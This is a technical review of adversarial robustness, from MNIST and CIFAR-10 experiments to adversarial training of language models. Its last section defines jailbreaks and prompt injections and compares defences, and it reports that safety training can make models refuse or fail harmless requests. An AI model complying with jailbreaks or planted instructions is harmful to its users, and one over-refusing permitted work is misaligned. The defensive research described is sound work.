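Yang and colleagues argue that robustness and accuracy do not inherently conflict on image datasets such as MNIST. They call a distribution r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. For such data, they construct a classifier that is perfect on clean inputs and under every attack of size up to r. It assigns each input to the class whose nearest member is closest.

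An unaltered digit is at distance zero from its own class and at least 2r from every other. Moving it by less than r changes each distance by less than r, so it stays closer than r to its own class and further than r from all the others, and its label does not change. With a separation of 0.737, this holds for any ℓ∞ attack below 0.368.

The argument also gives a reason not to extend the theorem in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* to real images. The theorem proves that robustness and accuracy conflict in a synthetic data model where the classes overlap and the attacker's budget is at least as large as the gap between the weak features' class means. In real image datasets, Yang and colleagues found that budgets were well below the separation between classes.

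They also trained two convolutional networks on MNIST at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 and attacked them with ten steps of PGD. They included TRADES twice, once with a small weight and once with a large one on the term that penalizes changes in predictions under attack.

| Training | Smaller network, clean | Smaller network, robust | Larger network, clean | Larger network, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.20% | 59.83% | 99.51% | 86.01% |
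| PGD | 99.31% | 97.21% | 99.48% | 98.03% |
| TRADES, light | 99.26% | 96.60% | 99.58% | 98.10% |
| TRADES, heavy | 97.54% | 93.68% | 99.59% | 98.73% |

With the heavy weight, the smaller network misread 166 more clean digits than it did after ordinary training, while the larger one lost no clean accuracy and was the most robust network in the comparison. The smaller network reached only 97.5% clean accuracy on its own training images, so it lacked the capacity to fit them under this loss function, and the digits themselves did not force the drop in accuracy.

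One limit of the separation argument is that the theorem covers every example a class could contain, while Yang and colleagues measured a finite collection. They acknowledge this, and reply that pairs of nearly identical images with different labels must be rare if none appear in the test set. That is reasonable for an accuracy measured on the same test set, though some MNIST digits are ambiguous even to people.

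The constructed classifier also requires every member of each class to be known in advance. A real classifier has only the training images, and the nearest-neighbour method that LeCun and colleagues tested, which uses them in much the same way, labelled only 95% of test digits correctly. A test digit can be far from every training image of other digits and even further from every image of its own. Because the classes are separated, a robust and accurate classifier exists, but 60,000 examples may not be enough to find it. Yang and colleagues accept that current methods fall short and attribute this to how the networks are trained, partly because robust networks do worse on new images than on their training images. In the smaller network trained with PGD, robust accuracy was 2.7 points lower on test digits than on training digits.

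The last limit is that MNIST contains only a small part of the images people would recognise as digits. The closest three and five in the dataset may be far apart, while someone with an image editor can make a five much closer to that three. Experiments with human raters have tested this.

### Changes that people notice and networks do not

An ordinary adversarial example changes the network's answer but not the digit. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) looked for small changes that do the opposite, so that people see a different digit but the network keeps its old answer. The same five researchers extended this work in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020).

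Their search used no network as a target. For each test digit, it took the training images of other digits and rotated them by up to 20 degrees, shifted them by up to six pixels, and slanted and resized them. None of this normally changes how people read a digit. The search then picked the closest result and altered the test digit to resemble it, under one of two limits:

- **Few pixels.** The method kept only the pixels that differed by more than 0.5, grouped them into clusters, and tried every combination of clusters. A generative network scored which combination looked most like the new digit. This halved the number of changed pixels, to a median of 25 among the successful images.
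- **Small changes.** Each pixel moved towards the new digit by at most 0.3 or 0.4, the two ℓ∞ budgets.

The researchers made 100 images with each method, and one of them also altered 50 test digits by hand. Forty people then labelled 100 images each, half of which were unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the raters agreed on a new label. All raters agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and over 90% agreed on the other two.

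| Alteration | Share of digits that changed for people |
|---|---|
| Few pixels | 55% |
| ℓ∞ budget 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| ℓ∞ budget 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ budget 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| ℓ∞ budget 0.4, by hand | 88% |

Some of these counts may be slightly high. Of the 100 few-pixel images, the text of the 2019 paper reports that 48 reached the 70% threshold for a new label, 34 kept the old one and 18 had no consensus. For the ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the text gives 14 successes instead of 21. The higher figures probably count every image whose most common label changed, which is the rule the researchers used to select images for testing networks.

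At a limit of 0.4, a person changed more than twice as many digits as the algorithm did, so the automatic results greatly understate how often a perturbation within that limit can change the digit.

### Robust networks keep the old label

Tramèr and colleagues then gave the successful images to several published networks, all 99% accurate on clean digits. The table shows how often each network agreed with the new label people had chosen.

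| Network | Few pixels | ℓ∞ budget 0.3 | ℓ∞ budget 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Trained on ℓ2 attacks, budget 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| Trained on ℓ∞ attacks, budget 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Schott's generative classifier | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| The same with rounded pixels | 47% | 0% | 8% |

The network trained on ℓ2 attacks did worst on the few-pixel images. It recognised the new digit in about 15 of 55 cases, compared with 44 for the ordinary network. These alterations usually exceed its training budget of 2, so the training also made the network miss meaningful changes larger than that budget.

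Part of the difference may come from using a ResNet-18 as the ordinary network, since its 18 layers make it much deeper than LeNet. In the 2019 paper, a different ordinary network agreed with people on only 54% of the few-pixel images and none of the ℓ∞ images. The network trained on ℓ2 attacks is still far worse than that network on few-pixel changes, but the ℓ∞-trained network and the generative classifier are not.

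Tramèr and colleagues supported the main finding with a more controlled experiment. They trained networks with the same layers as Mądry and colleagues' network, varying only the ℓ∞ budget from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained with larger budgets agreed with people less often on the altered digits. Even a network trained at 0.2 did worse than an undefended one on images altered by 0.3 or more. Networks trained on ℓ1 attacks showed the same pattern on images with a few pixels changed.

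A valid proof of robustness can certify the wrong label, because it treats the original label as correct even when the altered image shows another digit. Tramèr and colleagues tested a published network with a valid certificate of 87% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4. On their 100 automatically altered images at that budget, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the raters on only 63%. On the 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with them on 12%.

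### Why the test set does not expose the problem

These networks score 99% on clean digits even though they ignore real changes to a digit. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to the narrowness of MNIST. Its digits are centred, upright and nearly black and white, so some features predict the label in MNIST but would not in general. For example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 does not define an eight, but in MNIST it is fairly predictive of one and hard to change with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4.

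They make this precise with a small model. One feature is +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign defines the true label. Another is +1 or −1, and in the curated data it almost always has the same sign, although the task doesn't require this. A classifier that uses only the larger feature is accurate and withstands any ℓ∞ attack up to 0.99. But changing the smaller feature by just over 0.5 reverses the true label without changing the classifier's prediction. Training for robustness at a budget of 0.9 would favor this classifier.

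Such shortcuts would be less useful if the training data varied more. When Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted each digit before attacking it during training, high robustness at large budgets became harder to reach, and the networks agreed with people more often. Networks trained at large budgets still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

No single distance measure can fully separate changes that alter the digit from changes that don't. With an ℓ2 budget of 4, an attacker can turn 16 black pixels white, enough to close a gap in a stroke, or brighten the whole image by 0.14 without changing the digit. A classifier should be robust to the brightening but may not need to be robust to the closed gap, even though both changes have the same ℓ2 norm. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance measure that always puts images of the same digit closer together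 than images of different digits is as hard as solving the classification task.

### Sensible ℓ2 budgets for MNIST

The raters saw no images made under an ℓ2 limit, but we can calculate the ℓ2 length of the few-pixel changes. Changing 25 pixels by between 0.5 and 1 each gives a length between 2.5 and 5. In one example, changing 20 pixels turned a three into a five, a length of at most 4.5. Half of the successful images changed 25 pixels or fewer, so at a budget of 5 an attacker can turn at least a quarter of test digits into a different digit. A classifier that always agreed with people would have a robust accuracy of at most about 75% at that budget, and one that scored higher would be mislabeling some of the changed digits.

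If an altered image that people read as a different digit lies within 5 of the original, their midpoint is within 2.5 of both, so no classifier can be robust on both at a budget of 2.5. This is consistent with the separation that Yang and colleagues measured, because the altered images are not in MNIST. Errors on them also don't affect test accuracy, so a network can gain robust accuracy at 2.5 or 3 by extending a digit's label to images that people would read differently.

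Up to a budget of about 2, robust accuracy is a sensible goal for most digits. Between 2.5 and 4, whether it is sensible depends on the digit. Jacobsen and colleagues found some pairs of digits much easier to turn into each other than others, and warned that one budget may not suit a whole dataset. This favours methods such as MMA, which gives each image its own budget. With a fixed budget of 4 to 5 or more, a model must give the original label to many images that now show another digit in order to count as robust. Even if the robustness up to 4.5 that early tests seemed to show had been real, it would not have been clearly desirable.

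These limits are more likely too high than too low, because the search did not minimise ℓ2 length and people working by hand found changes the algorithm missed. Having raters judge digits altered under ℓ2 budgets of 2, 3 and 4 could show that some digits change at a budget of 2 as well.

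## What changes on larger image datasets

On MNIST, adversarial training substantially lowers clean accuracy only at budgets where an attacker can start to turn one digit into another. On photographs, it lowers clean accuracy by much more, and does so at budgets far below that point. Most of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as frog, ship and truck. Some comes from ImageNet, which has larger photographs and many more classes.

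### The same training on CIFAR-10

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* applies the same PGD training to CIFAR-10 as to MNIST. The CIFAR-10 network is a ResNet, a convolutional network in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. After ordinary training, its clean accuracy is 92.20%. Researchers usually give budgets for photographs in 255ths because image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255.

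| ℓ2 budget | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Extra clean images misread, of 10,000 | Robust accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training | Robust points gained per clean point lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20/255 (0.08) | 91.77% | 43 | 45.60% | 84.70% | 91 |
| 80/255 (0.31) | 88.38% | 382 | 8.80% | 68.69% | 16 |
| 320/255 (1.25) | 75.75% | 1,645 | 3.30% | 39.76% | 2 |

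As on MNIST, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls as the budget grows, but the fall starts at a much smaller budget. MNIST networks lost no measurable clean accuracy up to a budget of 1.5, and small budgets may have helped slightly. The smallest budget on CIFAR-10 brought no gain. It led to 43 fewer correctly classified images, which could be partly chance, but the losses of 382 and 1,645 images at larger budgets are far too large to be explained by chance.

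Adversarial training at these three budgets reduces total errors if an attacker alters more than 1.1%, 6.0% or 31% of inputs, respectively. On MNIST, the corresponding shares were 0.9%, 5% and 32%, at budgets of 2, 3 and 4. The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy is therefore almost the same on the two datasets, but the CIFAR-10 budgets are 3 to 26 times smaller.

Weak attacks distort the CIFAR-10 figures too. The ordinary network's reported accuracy is 3.30% at an ℓ2 budget of 320/255, but an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 4/255 reduced its accuracy to 0.08%. Changing each of the 3,072 colour values by at most 4/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of at most 0.87, which is below the ℓ2 budget of 1.25. The ℓ2 attacker could have used the same perturbations, so the network's true robust accuracy at 320/255 is at most 0.08%. The adversarially trained network's reported accuracy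 of 39.76% may also be too high.

Training on half clean and half attacked images recovers a smaller share of the lost clean accuracy on photographs than on digits. On MNIST, at an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, it removed seven eighths of the loss. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 320/255, it removed just over a third, raising clean accuracy from 75.75% to 81.74% but lowering robust accuracy from 39.76% to 34.45%.

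### Why equal budgets are not equally hard

The ℓ2 norm adds up changes over the whole image, so its value depends on how many pixels the image has. Suppose an MNIST digit is enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels by turning each pixel into a block of four equal ones. The digit looks the same, but each pixel's change now counts four times in the sum of squares, so the perturbation's ℓ2 norm doubles. A budget of 2 on the small image therefore corresponds to a budget of 4 on the large one.

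Researchers use smaller ℓ2 budgets for larger images, although this reasoning implies they should use larger ones. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* gives the following settings for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet that merges similar classes into a few broad ones, such as dogs, birds and insects. The ImageNet column assumes the usual input of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels.

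| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values per image | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Standard ℓ2 budget for training | 1.5 | 0.314 | 1 |
| The same budget spread over all values, in steps of 1/255 | 13.7 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| ℓ2 budget used to produce visible changes | 4 | 4.7 | 40 |

If an attacker spreads the ImageNet budget evenly across an image, each colour value changes by less than one of the 255 steps in an image file. The last row comes from a separate experiment, in which the researchers chose budgets large enough to change the true class of an image. The training budget is 38% of that larger budget on MNIST, 7% on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on Restricted ImageNet. These comparisons are rough because the researchers chose the larger budgets to make the changes visible and did not measure the budget at which the true class changes.

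Another way to match budgets is by how much they reduce an ordinary network's accuracy. Under the strongest attacks, an ordinary MNIST network keeps 46% accuracy at a budget of 1 and 7% at 1.5. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network falls to nearly the same levels, 46% and 9%, at budgets of 0.08 and 0.31.

Even at matched difficulty, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy much more on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. At the first pair of budgets, it reduces the number of clean images classified correctly by 43 on CIFAR-10 and by no measurable amount on MNIST. At the second pair, the reductions are 382 on CIFAR-10 and seven on MNIST. The choice of units therefore explains why the budgets differ, but not why clean accuracy falls more on CIFAR-10.

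One likely reason is that photographs contain more features that are useful on clean images but easy to reverse, such as faint textures. In the models with normally distributed classes, adversarial training suppressed features of this kind. Another possible reason is that learning to resist small perturbations teaches a network less about photographs than about digits. The researchers suggest this to explain why, when training images are few, adversarial training clearly raises clean accuracy on MNIST but raises it less on CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet.

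Some of the loss in the CIFAR-10 table probably comes from the ResNet's small size rather than from the photographs. Its layers have only 16 to 64 feature maps, which with the usual 3 by 3 kernels gives roughly half a million parameters. The LeNet-style network has 3.3 million for a much easier task. Mądry and colleagues had already found on MNIST that a network can be large enough to classify clean images but too small for PGD training.

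### Robust accuracy that falls late in training

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that during adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images peaks and then declines, even though the loss on attacked training images keeps falling. They call this robust overfitting. In ordinary training, test accuracy tends to keep improving or stay level, so developers usually train for as long as they can.

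They measured it with PGD on four datasets. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The table shows their error rates as accuracies.

| Dataset | Norm and budget | Highest robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end | Decline, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 74.8% | 73.6% | 1.2 |
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
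| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 43.2% | 37.5% | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 76/255 | 37.0% | 5.2% | 31.8 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

On CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ attacks, robust accuracy peaked shortly after pass 100 through the training data, when Rice and colleagues first cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. Smaller updates let the network fit the attacked training images more closely, but most of what it then learns does not carry over to new images. When they lowered the learning rate more smoothly, robust accuracy still declined after its peak, and the peak was lower.

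The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping a version of the network saved near the peak. This changes the ranking of training methods. With early stopping, plain PGD training reached 56.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 56.6% for the published TRADES network, which also used early stopping. When Rice and colleagues let TRADES run to the end, it fell to 49.4%. They conclude that early stopping alone matches nearly all the reported gains of newer methods over PGD training.

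The CIFAR-10 result for ATENT fits this conclusion. Jagatap and colleagues report 57.23% accuracy for ATENT at the same budget, compared with 56.8% for early-stopped PGD training and 56.6% for TRADES. ATENT's lead over PGD training is 43 images, which is less than the standard error of a single accuracy near 57% (about 50 images).

Choosing the best version of a network on the test set also slightly overstates its accuracy. Early stopping should use separate validation images, as the MMA experiments did on MNIST. Rice and colleagues also tried penalizing large weights, hiding part of each training image, and blending pairs of images, but none of these improved much on early stopping. Larger networks reached higher robust accuracy, but it still fell late in training.

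Their four datasets do not include MNIST, so the size of any decline there is uncertain, but it is probably small. The smallest decline in the table, 1.2 points, came from another digit task under ℓ2 attacks. In one of Yang and colleagues' PGD-trained networks, robust accuracy also differed by only 2.7 points between training and test digits, which leaves little room for the kind of overfitting seen on photographs.

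### Hundreds of millions of generated images

In tests by Rice and colleagues, adding unlabelled photographs was the only method that exceeded the robust accuracy of early stopping. It did so only at some points in training, and robust accuracy varied widely from one pass through the data to the next. Later work took this approach much further, using images made by generative networks.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on up to 500 million image samples. They used WideResNets, which are ResNets with many more feature maps in each layer. Training used the TRADES loss and a ten-step PGD attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, so each update took about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Their strongest runs used seven generated images for every real photograph.

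They tested the networks with AutoAttack.

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous best with a standard WideResNet (2023) | 267 million | – | 70.69% |
| Smaller network, more images, same compute | 79 million | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| Trained on generated images only | – | 93.27% | 71.7% |
| Largest run | – | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The second row shows that the 2023 network was too large for the number of images it was trained on. With the same amount of computation, a network less than a third of its size reached almost a point higher robust accuracy by training on more images. A large network is still necessary, since even this smaller one has 24 times as many parameters as the MNIST network.

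The third row shows that generated images can replace real ones altogether. This agrees with the theoretical finding that robust accuracy can require far more examples than clean accuracy. On MNIST, a network trained on 60,000 digits already loses almost no clean accuracy at moderate budgets, so extra images can help much less.

### Predicting robustness from size and data

Bartoldson and colleagues also tested the limits of this approach by training networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower FID is better, and zero means that the statistics match exactly. Their seven sets of generated images had FIDs from 1.65 to 35.5.

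They then fitted formulas that predict the test loss, a mixture of the losses on clean and attacked images. With N for the number of parameters, D for the number of training images and F for the FID, one of them is

L = A/N^α + B(1 + F)^s / D^β + E(1 + F)^t,

where the other letters stand for fitted constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the training set grows. The third is a floor that remains however large both become. Poor images raise the floor and also make each extra image less useful. With perfect images, the fitted floor is 0.48. With images at an FID of 1.76, it is 0.56.

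A developer can also use the formula to decide how to divide additional compute between a larger network and more images. The best number of parameters grows as the 0.48 power of compute and the best number of images as the 0.52 power. With 100 times the compute, a developer should make the network about 9 times larger and use about 11 times as many images. For the worst generated images, a simpler fit gave powers of 0.73 and 0.27, because adding more poor images helps little and most of the compute is better used on a larger network. A network half the optimal size, trained for longer, needs only about 10% more total compute to reach the same predicted loss.

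Under this prediction, robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024. The largest run used a little over 10²¹ operations.

The evidence for the 90% limit depends on the formula used. Two of the three fits include a floor on the loss, so they necessarily predict that progress will stop. The third is a power law without a floor. For images with an FID of 1.76, it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, below the floors of 0.55 and 0.56 in the other two. Bartoldson and colleagues regard the three approaches as broadly in agreement, but the approaches differ on whether a limit exists. The fits cover only WideResNets and ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, so the numbers can't be applied to ℓ2 attacks or to ImageNet.

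### Photographs that people also misread

Human judgement provides independent evidence of a limit on robust accuracy. The network with 73.71% robust accuracy misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team labelled the altered versions of those images, and on average they chose the original label for about 64% of them. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 altered images correctly, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%.

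The researchers counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave its original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images no longer matched their labels. In 39% of those, the attack had produced a recognisable picture of something else, and most raters made the same mistake as the network. The rest of the 727 were too unclear to identify. Leaving out all 727 would raise the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%.

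On MNIST, people deliberately altering digits needed ℓ∞ changes of 0.3 to 0.4 per pixel to change what other people saw. On CIFAR-10, an attack aimed at a network changed what people saw with changes of 0.03. CIFAR-10 photographs are small and blurred, and some are hard to recognise even before an attack. The network's robustness also matters. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* shows that large perturbations computed against ordinary networks look like noise, while those against adversarially trained networks often make the image resemble another class. To fool a robust network, an attacker has to change the features that people use.

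The human estimate of 90% is very close to the predicted limit, but this may be a coincidence. Three raters from one research team are a small sample, and the attack searched for images that would fool the network, not the raters. Human errors also don't set a strict limit on a network's accuracy. A network may still give the original label to an image that people misread, as robust MNIST networks often did, and this counts as correct.

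### How much clean accuracy robust networks still lose

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* reports that PGD training with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lowered a small ResNet's clean accuracy from 92.20% to 79.57% and gave a robust accuracy of 41.93%. Six years later, the strongest network of Bartoldson and colleagues reached 93.68% clean accuracy, more than the ResNet had without adversarial training, and 73.71% robust accuracy under a harder attack.

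Ordinary classifiers also improved. Bartoldson and colleagues put the best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 100%, which leaves a gap of roughly six points. This gap is not strictly comparable with the earlier 12.6 points, which separate two versions of one network, because it is between networks with different designs and training data. The narrowing still suggests that much of the early loss in accuracy came from small networks and too few images. Six points is about 600 test images, far more than the 45 lost on MNIST at an ℓ2 budget of 2.

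RobustBench makes this gap easy to follow, because its leaderboard lists each network's clean accuracy beside its robust accuracy and marks whether the developers used extra training data. It has separate rankings for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. Most entries have only been tested with attacks, but RobustBench also accepts networks with proofs of robustness.

Measuring robustness requires strong attacks, as it does on MNIST, and the leaderboard was designed with this in mind from the start. *RobustBench*, the paper that describes it, reports that AutoAttack found lower robust accuracies than the original publications in almost every case. The organisers also invite attacks designed for a particular network, in case AutoAttack overestimates its robustness. For networks with standard adversarial training, the choice between these strong attacks usually makes little difference. Bartoldson and colleagues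 note that accuracies under a 40-step PGD attack are only about one point higher than under AutoAttack, a gap similar to the drop under stronger attacks on the ℓ2-trained MNIST network.

### MNIST as one test among four

Researchers still use MNIST to check that a training method works on more than one kind of data. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents 140 tasks in which an AI agent, a language model that can edit and run code, tries to improve one component of a machine-learning system. In one task, the agent tries to find a better method of adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks. It may change only the loss and the attack used in training, while the data, networks, optimiser and test attacks stay fixed.

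Each method has to work in four settings: a small convolutional network on MNIST, two networks on CIFAR-10, and one on CIFAR-100. The agent sees ordinary training, PGD training, TRADES and two later methods as baselines. In each setting, the worst baseline scores 0 and the best scores 0.5. The task score is the geometric mean of the four scores, so one low score reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. For example, a method that scores 0.6 in each of the three CIFAR settings and 0.1 on MNIST gets 0.38 instead of 0.48.

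The results show how poorly MNIST can predict success on photographs. Of the methods from five agents, the one by Qwen 3.6 Plus did worst on MNIST and best on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It minimises

clean loss + w × attacked loss + 6w × disagreement,

where the disagreement term resembles the one in TRADES. The weight w is one minus the network's confidence in the correct label under attack, so training concentrates on images that the attack still fools.

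An expert reviewer for the benchmark suggested that this weighting helps on harder tasks but makes training unstable on MNIST. It may also cancel most of the adversarial training on MNIST. If the network gives the correct digit a probability of 99% under attack, w is 0.01 and the attacked image hardly affects the update. On a photograph where that probability is 40%, w is 0.6. Lyu and colleagues did not test the weighting separately, so the cause is still unknown.

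## Adversarial training of language models compared

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train it to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions to build a weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to comply anyway. A prompt injection is an instruction that an outsider plants in material the model reads for its user, such as an email or a web page. Developers use adversarial training against both. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's use of it on its Gemini models.

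### An attacker without a budget

An altered digit keeps its label only if it still looks like the same digit, so the attack needs a size limit. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that jailbreaks have no such limit. A harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the prompt, so the attacker can use any prompt of any length.

Researchers have no agreed way to measure the distance between texts either. Deleting the word "not" changes one word and reverses the meaning, while a complete paraphrase may preserve the meaning. The ℓ2 norm has a milder version of this problem on MNIST, where brightening a whole digit and closing a gap in a stroke can be changes of the same ℓ2 size.

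Without a distance between prompts, researchers can't define a prompt's margin or plot robust accuracy against ε. They usually report the attack success rate after a fixed number of attempts instead. Fixing the number of attempts limits the attacker's effort but not the input, so its MNIST counterpart is the number of PGD starting points.

The right answer for a language model is also a matter of policy. MNIST supplies a correct label for every digit, and people begin to dispute it only at large perturbation budgets. Harm has no formal definition, so researchers often use another language model to judge the answers. Rando and colleagues note that many such judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it contains nothing harmful.

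Prompt injections are easier to score, because the model either did what the attacker wanted, such as sending an email, or didn't. But a standard test, which searches the output for a word that signals a successful attack, still makes errors. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) checked 1,024 outputs by hand and found that the test had wrongly counted 67 of them (6.5%) as successful attacks, often because the word appeared inside a longer one. That error is larger than most of the differences between training methods on MNIST.

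Robustness can conflict with ordinary performance in both digit classifiers and language models because inputs that need different responses can become indistinguishable. No classifier can be robust on two differently labelled digits if an attacker can turn both into the same image. Similarly, someone with a harmful purpose and someone with a harmless one may send a language model identical words, so refusing protects against the first person but fails the second. Researchers can calculate the lowest possible error for digits from the distances between images, but they have no such distances for prompts.

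### The same objective, applied to prompts

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, give the standard objective for jailbreaks. In words, it minimises

−average[ln p(safe answer | x̂) + ln(1 − p(harmful answer | x̂))] − average[ln p(good answer | ordinary prompt)],

where x̂ is the altered version of a harmful request that makes the harmful answer most likely. As with digits, the attack is an inner maximum and training is an outer minimum.

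The last term resembles the clean half of half-and-half training, but its ordinary prompts come from a separate dataset, not clean versions of the attacked prompts. Without that term, a model could reach a low loss by refusing everything. Small MNIST networks failed for the same reason when they gave every image the same label.

The inner maximum is much harder to find in text. An attack can brighten a pixel by 0.01, but it can only change a token by replacing it with a different one, so it can't take small steps up the gradient. Continuous adversarial training avoids this by perturbing each token's embedding, the list of numbers that the model's first layer turns the token into. It adds a perturbation δᵢ to each embedding, with ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε, and finds it with PGD. This is the same as ℓ2 training on digits, except that each token has its own ball. Fu and Wang set ε to 0.05, so the perturbation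 of a 100-token prompt can have a total length of up to 0.05 × √100 = 0.5. Training took less than 17 minutes for each of their models.

Latent adversarial training, the subject of *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024), perturbs the activations of later layers. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) describes an inner loop that searches for a perturbation that makes a bad answer more likely, and an outer loop that trains the model to give the desired answer despite the perturbation. If developers can't foresee the bad answers, the inner loop only makes the desired answer less likely. This version is closest to the MNIST attack, which raises the loss on the correct digit without targeting a particular wrong one.

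### Why perturbing embeddings might help against text

A perturbed embedding usually doesn't correspond to any token, and a real attacker can only supply text. Training therefore uses different perturbations from those the model will face. On MNIST, protection carried over well from ℓ2 to ℓ1 attacks but hardly at all from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 attacks.

Fu and Wang offer an explanation based on a simplified linear transformer that learns regression problems from N examples in its prompt. The attacker may move M of the examples by an ℓ2 distance of up to ρ. They prove that the error under attack is at most a constant plus a term proportional to

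(1 + Mρ²/N²) × Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴),

where the σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix and σ_min is the smallest. For a given matrix, a larger ε in training lowers this bound on the error from attacks on the input itself. However, the added constant doesn't shrink, and training with a larger ε may change the singular values too. The attacker in the theorem is also confined to a ball, which the author of a jailbreak is not.

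The length of the text an attacker adds could also serve as a budget, since it limits the attacker as ε does. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) combines a proof for a simplified model with tests on five real ones. It concludes that training on additions with a length of order √M is enough to defend against additions with a length of order M. If the attacker's additions became four times as long, the training additions would then need to be only twice as long. On MNIST, protection extends much less far beyond the training budget, since a network trained at an ℓ2 budget of 2 loses most of its robust accuracy at 3.

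### The cost in ordinary use

Fu and Wang trained six models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on 100 harmful requests under six attacks. To measure answer quality, they asked each model ordinary questions and had another model compare its answers with those of an older reference model. The win rate in the table is the share of these comparisons that the trained model won, adjusted for answer length. Attack success is the average over the six attacks.

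| Model | Attack success, original | Attack success, trained | Win rate, original | Win rate, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 60% | 8% | 77% | 37% |
| Mistral-7B | 60% | 5% | 91% | 16% |
| Llama-2-7B | 21% | 12% | 87% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 2% | 86% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 13% | 91% | 77% |
| Gemma-2B | 22% | 6% | 64% | 42% |

Adversarial training made every language model harder to attack but worsened its answers. The success rate of attacks on Mistral-7B fell by 55 points, while the model's win rate fell by 75 points. At an ℓ2 budget of 2, MNIST networks gained about 111 points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost. These trade-offs aren't strictly comparable, because a win rate can fall when answers merely become less polished. Averaging over attacks also makes the defence look stronger than it is, since a real attacker would choose whichever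 attack works best.

The loss depends heavily on the training method, as it does on MNIST. Fu and Wang's own variant adds a penalty that keeps the singular values of the embedding matrix close together. It raised Mistral's win rate to 29% and Vicuna's to 65%, but lowered Llama-3.1's to 30%. Most attacks on Vicuna also succeeded slightly more often. The variant also cuts the weight on the adversarial loss from 0.5 to 0.1, so some of the improvement may come from weaker adversarial training rather than the penalty.

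Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, show that a benchmark can miss a large drop in performance on harmless requests. Their method, WARDEN, weights each prompt in proportion to exp(L/τ), where L is the prompt's loss, so prompts with a higher loss get more weight. If two prompts have losses of 1 and 3, the second gets 88% of the weight at τ = 1 and 55% at τ = 10. One version reduced attack success on Llama-3-8B from 5% to zero. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 64.9% to 63.6%, but its score on 40 simple harmless requests fell from 100% to 65%.

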